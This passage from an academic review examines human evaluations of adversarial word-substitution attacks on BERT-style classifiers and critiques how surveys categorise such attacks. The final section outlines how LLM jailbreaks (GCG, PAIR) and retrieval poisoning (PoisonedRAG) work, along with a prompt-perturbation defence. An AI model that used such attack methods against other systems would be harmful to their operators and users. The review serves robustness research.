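Hauser and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate whether individual word substitutions preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The substitutions came from four attacks on BERT, run on news items and Yelp reviews. For each attack, the crowdworkers rated 100 word pairs alone and another 100 within an 11-word fragment of the text.

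With the fragment visible, TextFooler averaged 3.47, PWWS 2.70, BERT-Attack 2.55 and BAE 1.85. BAE had the strictest sentence check of the four but the worst rating, probably because BERT suggests words that fit the sentence whether or not they mean the same as the original word. In a trial run, many workers made a similar mistake and accepted "good" and "bad" as interchangeable, so Hauser and colleagues added a note explaining that fitting the same context was not enough.

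Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions scored above 5, or "somewhat agree", and the shares for the other attacks were between 3% and 13%. To estimate how many complete examples preserve meaning, Hauser and colleagues calculated

P(valid) = Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and q is the share of substitutions that readers accept. If q is 0.24, an example with one change has a 24% chance of passing, but one with three changes has only a 1.4% chance. The result was about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, which is the basis for the paper's claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks fail to preserve meaning.

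That estimate is probably too pessimistic. The formula assumes that whether one substitution is acceptable doesn't depend on the others. If acceptable substitutions cluster in certain texts, a larger share of complete examples will be valid than the formula predicts. Hauser and colleagues argue that the estimate is instead too optimistic, because a reader may reject several changes together after accepting each separately. They did not have readers judge complete examples, so their study cannot show which view is right. The estimate also counts an example as invalid if a single substitution is unacceptable, which is much stricter than asking whether the label has changed.

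### Labels survive more often than meanings

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 original and altered reviews of up to 50 words. Nine attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, produced the altered ones. Participants labeled each review positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. They later saw altered texts beside the originals and rated whether the meaning was preserved, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

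| Source of the text | Given the correct label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| HowNet attack | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| Genetic attack (faster version) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

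Across all nine attacks, readers mislabelled 28.1% of the altered reviews, compared with 11.2% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks raised the error rate by about 17 percentage points. Readers did little better than guessing on reviews altered by BAE and CLARE, while those altered by TextFooler were nearly as easy to label as the originals.

The suspicion figures probably overstate how noticeable typical attacks are. The survey included equal numbers of lightly and heavily altered texts, with up to 40% of the words changed for most attacks, and people were more suspicious of the heavily altered ones. The amount of change had no measurable effect on whether people labeled the texts correctly.

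The survey's results on grammar are hard to trust. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers were less suspicious of texts with grammar errors, and noticed fewer errors when more words had changed. But readers were asked whether a text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors. If the answers were reversed in the analysis, that would explain both results, as well as why CLARE had the most errors when readers saw its texts alone but the fewest added errors when they also saw the originals.

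In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) also found that the correct label often stays the same after a text is altered. They had 43 crowdworkers try to fool RoBERTa on 170 IMDB reviews by replacing single words, and showed them the model's new answer after each attempt. The workers succeeded 86% of the time in a practice task with no rules about meaning, but only 49% of the time when they had to preserve meaning and grammar.

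Other participants then rated the sentiment of the successful examples and of those from four automatic attacks. They gave the original label to 58% of the human-written examples, compared with 93% for TextFooler, 86% for the genetic attack and 82% each for BAE and the HowNet attack. People trying to change the model's answer apparently often changed the review's sentiment too, despite the instructions. The analysis left out 80 texts whose average rating was exactly in the middle of the scale, which may have raised all these percentages by removing ambiguous cases.

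The human-written examples read about as naturally as the automatic ones and needed far fewer queries. Among examples that kept their sentiment, the workers averaged 10.9 queries, TextFooler 515 and the HowNet attack about 141,000. The workers' average excludes the queries used to show them which words mattered most to the model.

Long reviews can more easily keep their label when their meaning changes. In one of them, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies". Readers still gave the review the lowest sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was so negative. This may also explain why BAE kept the label for 82% of these reviews but only 55% of the much shorter ones in the 2023 survey.

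The studies agree more than their headline figures suggest. When readers labelled TextFooler's texts, they gave the original label 93% of the time in one study and 86% in another. When readers rated how well its changes preserved meaning, the average rating was 57% of the way up the scale used by Morris and colleagues, 41% for Hauser and colleagues, and 49% for Dyrmishi and colleagues. TextFooler usually preserves a review's sentiment but damages the rest of its meaning. This damage matters less in sentiment analysis than in textual entailment.

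### Examples that annotators discarded

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used people to filter examples for a permanent test set, usually called AdvGLUE. It covers five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. They first kept only examples that fooled three models based on BERT and RoBERTa, and discarded word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed. Five trained annotators then labelled each remaining example. An example passed if at least four of them chose its original label.

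The table gives averages over eight automatic attacks, including TextFooler, TextBugger and the paraphrase network of Iyyer and colleagues.

| Task | Success before filtering | Success after filtering | Successful examples discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 63.5% | 6.5% | 85.8% |
| Entailment (MultiNLI) | 65.5% | 3.8% | 93.4% |
| Entailment (RTE) | 71.4% | 6.9% | 87.1% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 64.3% | 3.9% | 94.9% |
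| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 42.3% | 2.0% | 96.1% |

The paper's breakdown doesn't support the claim in its abstract that about 90% of the examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples before any annotator saw them, often because they failed to fool all three models. Of the rest, 30% to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed with one another, and another 20% to 30% because they agreed on a different label. Roughly 30% to 50% of the examples the annotators saw therefore passed.

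TextBugger, which mostly misspells words, did best overall. On sentiment, annotators agreed much more often about its examples than about TextFooler's. This fits the evidence that readers can usually understand misspelled words.

The finished test set also includes human-written examples and added distracting sentences, which did not go through the same filter. The average score of DeBERTa, one of the strongest models tested, fell from 92.7 on the ordinary tasks to 60.9 on this set, and ELECTRA's fell from 93.2 to 41.7. Wang and colleagues had not used either model as a target when they chose the examples. Removing invalid examples greatly lowers the success rates of attacks, but the models still have real weaknesses.

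### Newer attacks

Some later attack papers still rely on automatic measures of quality. *Q-FAKER* scores its texts on sentence similarity, fluency and added grammar errors. The RL-ATTACK paper of November 2026 cites higher sentence similarity as an advantage over several label-only attacks. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives the usual reason for relying on automatic measures, that human judgements are slow and expensive to collect.

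In the recent studies that had people check the examples, many examples failed. This was true of both the 2026 tests of LBA and the 2025 work on cat facts and other triggers, in which a language model wrote the additions. The two studies used different tasks and different kinds of change, so they do not show whether attacks written by language models preserve meaning better than word replacement.

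### Does an attacker need to be subtle?

Earlier researchers often assumed that a good attack must go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues wrote in their survey that the changes in a practical attack must be imperceptible to people and preserve grammar and meaning.

Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, argued that crude changes to letters are more realistic than paraphrases in settings such as social media. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) extended this argument in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* They pointed out that researchers use adversarial examples for security, evaluation, explaining models and producing training data, but often fail to separate these purposes. For security research, they called for tests on security tasks and attacks that serve a real attacker's goals. They released Advbench, a collection of security datasets, and a simple rule-based attack.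 *Q-FAKER* uses Advbench's tasks on disinformation, toxicity, spam and sensitive information, but keeps the conventional measures of similarity and fluency.

An attacker sometimes has to preserve a text's content but need not hide the change. A person trying to get an insult past a moderation filter may not care if everyone notices the odd spelling, as long as the insult is still clear. Morris and colleagues give the example of an illegally shared PDF, whose readers know that someone has altered it and don't mind.

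Other attackers have more reason to be subtle. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news or a phishing email has to persuade a person after it gets past the filter, and awkward wording may give it away. They also conclude that researchers should specify the system and attacker they have in mind and choose criteria to match. The two positions are closer than the title of the 2022 paper suggests. Under either position, a hateful message is not a successful attack if the changes have removed the hate.

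### Testing the model instead of ranking attacks

In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (2023), Chen and Gao's group reported that annotators judged only 25.5% of examples from a BERT-based attack to be valid, along with 20.0% from a synonym attack and 31.5% from one that added typos. In one invalid example, BERT-Attack changed "I love the way that it took chances" to "I hate the way that it took chances", so the change in the model's label was reasonable.

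Chen and colleagues propose replacing the competition for higher success rates with a standard test of each model. It covers eight kinds of change:

- **Characters:** typos, look-alike symbols and misspellings that sound the same.
- **Words:** synonyms, words that fit the context and different grammatical endings.
- **Sentences:** changed structure and added distractions.

The test applies each kind of change at several strengths and reports two accuracies. Average accuracy covers all the altered versions of a text, while worst-case accuracy counts a text as correct only if the model gets every version right. In one test of RoBERTa, changes made by fixed rules at the lightest setting lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 90.1% and worst-case accuracy to 35.5%. Someone able to try 100 versions of each text could therefore find an error in almost two-thirds of the texts.

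To limit the effect of invalid examples, the final score gives more weight to light changes. Starting with the heaviest setting, it combines the accuracies θ one at a time:

Vₜ = β · Vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · θₜ

With β at 0.5, the lightest setting counts for half the final score and the next lightest for a quarter. According to the paper, a smaller β gives more weight to heavily altered texts, but under the formula it gives them less.

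This approach avoids a single similarity threshold, which might reject a harmless typo but accept a synonym that changes the meaning. It assumes that smaller changes are more likely to be valid. This is reasonable on average, and Chen and colleagues report support from human annotators, but it does not protect against a single substitution such as "just" for "hardly".

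## The surveys and how they sort the field

Surveys are the easiest way into a literature this large, but the main ones choose papers by different rules, sort them into different categories, and contain a fair number of mistakes. For example, *Adversarial natural language processing* (Shaw, Ansari and Ekin, 2025) sums up TextFooler's results as "effective model attacks that maintain semantic content". That is what TextFooler's inventors originally claimed, but in 2020 readers judged that many of its substitutions changed what a text meant.

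### Which papers get in

Shaw and colleagues give the most explicit selection rule. They searched Google Scholar, IEEE Xplore and ScienceDirect for "Natural language processing", "Adversarial attack NLP" and "Adversarial defense NLP", then followed references backwards and forwards. They kept methods published between 2018 and 2024 and dropped preprints with fewer than 50 citations. They acknowledge that ignoring synonyms such as "text mining" left the search incomplete.

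A fixed citation threshold works against new papers. A preprint that gains two citations a month takes 25 months to reach 50, so a survey submitted in April 2025 could include it only if it appeared by March 2023. The looser rule that Zhang and colleagues used in 2019 avoids this problem. It relies more on the compilers' judgement of quality, but it suits a young field better.

The threshold does not explain every omission from the 2025 survey. The survey cites neither BERT-Attack nor BAE, although both appeared at a major conference in 2020 and so were not subject to the rule for preprints. Of the 12 attacks in its main table, 11 date from 2018 to 2020 and one from 2024. The defences it lists are more recent, with seven of the 11 dating from 2021 or later. One of the other four, Belinkov and Bisk's 2017 study of typos in translation, falls outside the survey's date range.

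The other surveys are vaguer. Wang and colleagues state no rule, and their table of attacks by task lists only 18 of the 43 attack papers they found. Aminul Huq and Tasnim Pervin's *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) also states no rule, and it omits both TextFooler and the paraphrase network of Iyyer and colleagues. It cites an early version of Wang and colleagues' survey in its introduction but leaves that survey out of its comparison of earlier surveys. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues say only that they reviewed "numerous methods" from recent years.

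Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) limit their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, to attacks that change individual tokens and leave the rough structure of the text alone. This excludes whole-sentence paraphrases and attacks that train a model to write adversarial texts. The scope is clear, but they don't explain how they searched for papers within it.

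### What the surveys sort by

Wang and colleagues sort attacks by the victim model's task, which helps someone who runs, say, a translation system. But ten of the 18 attacks in their table target classifiers, so they need other criteria to sort most of their material. They divide attacks on classifiers into untargeted and targeted ones, then into those based on the fast gradient sign method, those that solve an optimisation problem, and those that start from the most important words. These last three groups overlap, and Wang and colleagues put one 2017 attack in the first of them but add that it also belongs in the third. They also give Iyyer and colleagues' paraphrase network its own heading among the tasks, although it is a method that its inventors tested on two tasks.

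Zhang and colleagues give each attack five labels: the access it needs, its task, its goal, the level of text it changes, and the type of network it attacks. The labels can vary independently. They took the idea of describing an attacker's knowledge and goal from an earlier survey mostly about images. They organize their main discussion by access, with a separate section for attacks on systems that combine text with other data, such as images. None of the labels covers the search method or the constraints, although they divide white-box attacks into seven groups by technique.

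Huq and Pervin sort attacks by level, with a fourth group for attacks that work at several levels. They introduce a three-part division of defences from research on images, but discuss only two groups, adversarial training and everything else.

Goyal and colleagues treat defences in much more detail and divide them into three families:

- **Adversarial training** exposes the model to altered inputs as it learns. It has five subtypes, including one in which people write the examples.
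- **Perturbation control** finds and corrects changes in a text, or limits the directions in which its embeddings can shift.
- **Certification** supplies proofs of robustness.

The remaining defences go into a "miscellaneous" group. Pruthi and colleagues' spelling recogniser fits the second family well. Temperature scaling, which did best in Wang and Lin's comparison of defences, fits none of the three families because it does not use altered inputs, make corrections or provide proofs.

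Roth and colleagues object to sorting whole attacks into categories. They argue that labels such as access and level exaggerate the differences between attacks, many of which differ in only one part and would change category after a trivial modification. For example, DeepWordBug would move from the character level to the word level if it replaced its chosen words with synonyms instead of misspelling them, even if the rest of its procedure stayed the same.

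Roth and colleagues sort the parts of attacks, using the four-part framework behind TextAttack. The 2021 version of their survey lists six sources of replacements: any token, imitated human errors, look-alikes, lists of synonyms, neighbours in embedding space, and a language model's predictions. A later revision added phrases, rewrite rules, and changes to the words in front of homographs (words with several meanings). The survey sorts constraints by purpose: readability, meaning, distance from the original, and performance.

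The performance group contains rules that help the attack instead of protecting the text. Roth and colleagues place HotFlip's ban on misspellings that form other real words here because, they argue, it makes a word-level model treat the misspelling as an unknown word. That reason does not fit HotFlip's main victim, a model that took individual characters as input and had no token for unknown words. The ban also protects readers, who might not notice that one real word had replaced another.

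Some attacks do not fit this scheme properly. The 2021 table lists Jia and Liang's added sentences under goals, but not under transformations, search methods or constraints.

### TextFooler in three schemes

The table shows where TextFooler falls in three of these schemes, along with another attack in the same category. The first two rows apply the surveys' definitions, and the third gives Roth and colleagues' own classification.

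| Sorted by | TextFooler's place | Another attack in that place |
|---|---|---|
| Task (Wang and colleagues) | Classification, untargeted, based on important words; also entailment | DeepWordBug, under classification |
| Five properties (Zhang and colleagues) | Black-box; classification and entailment; untargeted; word-level; several types of network | The label-only attack of Maheshwary and colleagues |
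| Parts (Roth and colleagues) | Classification goal; neighbours in embedding space; importance ranking; semantic constraints | TextTricker (2020) |

Sorting attacks by task shows that TextFooler works on both classification and entailment. But it also puts TextFooler in the same group as DeepWordBug, so a reader would not learn that a spell checker can undo much of DeepWordBug's attack and does little against TextFooler's.

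Zhang and colleagues' labels separate those two attacks by level. A defender can also use the labels to tell roughly what access an attacker needs, but "black-box" covers both score-based and label-only attacks. A service that hides its probabilities blocks TextFooler's direct search but not Maheshwary and colleagues' attack.

Sorting attacks by their parts shows how TextFooler works and how little it differs from similar attacks. BAE has the same entries except for its source of candidates. But the table has no column for how much access an attack needs to the victim model. TextTricker can rank words by their gradients, which requires the model's parameters, whereas TextFooler needs only its output probabilities. Roth and colleagues discuss this difference in their text, but the table alone doesn't show it.

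The three schemes also do not show whether TextFooler compares each altered text with the previous version or with the original, although this setting strongly affects its results. The term "semantic constraints" covers both settings.

### One attack under several labels

The surveys often disagree about an attack's level, though level seems the easiest property to determine. The next table compares their labels for three attacks. A dash means the survey does not list the attack. AdvGen is a gradient-based attack on translation systems.

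| Attack | Wang and colleagues | Huq and Pervin | Goyal and colleagues | Shaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Several levels | Character | Character, and several levels | – |
| HotFlip | Character | Several levels | Several levels | Character |
| AdvGen | – | Sentence | Sentence | Word |

TextBugger and HotFlip are hard to label because each can change either letters or whole words. AdvGen replaces words, so "word" is the better label. Huq and Pervin may have put it at the sentence level because the models it attacks translate sentences. They also put another translation attack at the sentence level, which they describe as replacing one word. Goyal and colleagues give AdvGen and HotFlip the same labels as Huq and Pervin, but they cover many of the same attacks in a similar order, so they may not have chosen those labels independently.

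The surveys also disagree about what counts as an attack. Wang and colleagues list iAdv-Text as an attack, while Shaw and colleagues list it as a defence. Shaw and colleagues are right, because the formula that Wang and colleagues print for it adjusts the classifier's weights to minimise the classifier's loss, which is a way of training a model.

Shaw and colleagues make the opposite mistake by listing two attacks, one by Zang and colleagues and one by Maheshwary and colleagues, as defences, presumably because both groups also retrained models on the altered texts. Jin and colleagues did the same retraining with TextFooler, yet the survey lists it as an attack. The survey also labels the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues white-box, although their paper's title includes the words "Hard Label Black Box Setting".

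### Errors in the explanations

Shaw and colleagues illustrate a word-level attack that keeps the overall meaning by changing "The product is excellent" to "The product is terrible". The new sentence means the opposite, so a classifier that labels it negative is correct. They cite the DeepWordBug paper for this example, but DeepWordBug only misspells words.

Several of the survey's other references don't match its text. For a character-level attack, it cites *Definition modelling for appropriate specificity*, whose title suggests it is about writing definitions. It describes the 2021 paper by Guo and colleagues as an overview of attack techniques, although that paper introduces a single attack, GBDA. The survey's table also lists "binary" as the attacker's level of knowledge for two attacks, but the survey defines binary attacks as those on classifiers with two labels, so the term doesn't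 describe what the attacker knows.

Huq and Pervin contradict themselves on two points. They write that sentence-level attacks generally insert new sentences and that nobody has explored another approach, but then describe Zhao and colleagues' generator, which produces altered versions of whole sentences. They also write that nobody has introduced universal perturbations for text, though a few pages earlier they describe the universal triggers of Wallace and colleagues. They date another attack to 2008 but say it drew on research from 2013. Their complaint that text attacks had no standard toolkit was reasonable when they wrote it, but TextAttack and OpenAttack appeared the same year.

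Goyal and colleagues cover defences in detail but are less reliable on attacks. They describe importance-based attacks as choosing words by attention scores, the weights a model uses to combine information from different words, and give TextFooler as an example of a similar strategy. TextFooler ranks words by deletion and does not use attention scores. They also describe black-box attacks in general as querying the victim model, building a replica and attacking the replica. This is true of some transfer attacks, but TextFooler and most of its successors search for adversarial examples by querying the victim directly.

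They also describe the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues as replacing words at random, which leaves out the genetic search.

### Success rates from different tests

Wang and colleagues collected published results on the same datasets to determine which attack is best. The table gives the success rates they list.

| Dataset | Attack | Access | Victim | Success rate listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
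| IMDB | Genetic attack | Black-box | LSTM | 97% |
| IMDB | iAdv-Text | White-box | LSTM | 93.92% |
| IMDB | TextBugger | White-box | Character-level convolutional network | 86.7% |
| IMDB | Gong and colleagues | White-box | Convolutional network | 86.66% |
| IMDB | Samanta and Mehta | White-box | Convolutional network | 67.45% |
| DBPedia | iAdv-Text | White-box | LSTM | 99.01% |
| DBPedia | Text-fool | White-box | Character-level convolutional network | 84.7% |
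| DBPedia | DeepWordBug | Black-box | LSTM | 74.32% |

They conclude that white-box attacks are generally better, with the genetic attack as an exception. But the genetic attack is the only black-box attack listed for IMDB, and it has the highest success rate there. The conclusion therefore depends on DBPedia, a topic-classification dataset, where DeepWordBug did worse than two white-box methods, iAdv-Text and Text-fool. Because iAdv-Text trains classifiers, its two "success rates" are probably the accuracies of the trained models. If so, the only remaining comparison is between DeepWordBug and Text-fool, which were tested on different victim models and with different limits on how much of the text could change.

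Wang and colleagues also found that optimisation-based attacks did best. They give stricter constraints as the main reason, but stricter constraints should make attacks less successful. Of these surveys, the one by Roth and colleagues handles comparisons most carefully. They warn against using success rates to rank attacks with different constraints, and they rely on controlled tests by Yoo and colleagues to compare search methods.

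Huq and Pervin likewise promise to say which attacks and defences have the advantage. But they conclude that comparison is difficult because researchers use different datasets and victim models, and they do not rank the attacks.

Shaw and colleagues ran their own experiment on film reviews and tweets, using four combinations of convolutional and recurrent networks. They say they focused on gradient-based attacks, but they used nlpaug, a library for producing extra training data, to make random changes such as adding spelling errors and splitting words, none of which requires a gradient.

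Accuracy fell from 67–83% to 49–51% across Shaw and colleagues' eight tests, about what guessing would achieve on two equally common labels. Random misspellings did far less harm in Gao and colleagues' test on AG's News. Shaw and colleagues do not report how much of each text they changed, so heavy damage to the texts could explain the drop, and their result is hard to compare with any published attack.

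### Chat models in the older categories

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues noted that nobody had yet used adversarial examples to test the deep generative models that produced text at the time, which predated chat models. Most of the attacks they covered targeted systems with a narrow task and a fairly clear correct answer. The surveys by Wang and colleagues and by Huq and Pervin also appeared before ChatGPT.

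Roth and colleagues' revision mentions ChatGPT but barely covers attacks on chat models. It lists getting a chatbot to give incorrect advice as one of several realistic scenarios that researchers should study. It also suggests borrowing a technique used to train chat models. An attacker would collect human judgements of adversarial examples, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its scores to constrain the search. This could address the weakness of automatic similarity measures, but the search might find texts that score well and that a human reader would still reject.

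Shaw and colleagues do include attacks on large language models but fit them into the old levels. They label PoisonedRAG a word-level attack, although it plants whole texts in a collection that a language model searches before answering. They also put SmoothLLM at the word level, although it defends against jailbreaks such as GCG and PAIR, which that label doesn't describe well. GCG uses gradients to find a string of tokens to add to a request, and PAIR uses one language model to write and revise entire prompts for another.

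The survey also describes SmoothLLM inconsistently. According to its text, SmoothLLM trains a model on adversarial examples, but its table correctly lists it as making randomly altered copies of each incoming prompt. The error matters when choosing a defence, because altering prompts requires no retraining and can protect a model whose parameters the defender cannot change.

Sorting attacks by level assumes that each one changes part of an original text. GCG still roughly fits, since it adds to a request that stays intact, but PAIR may start from only a harmful aim, and PoisonedRAG leaves the user's question unchanged. Roth and colleagues' scheme suits GCG better than sorting by level, because the attack can be classified as a gradient search like HotFlip's with a new goal. PAIR would fall outside their survey, as paraphrase attacks do, because it rewrites the whole text.
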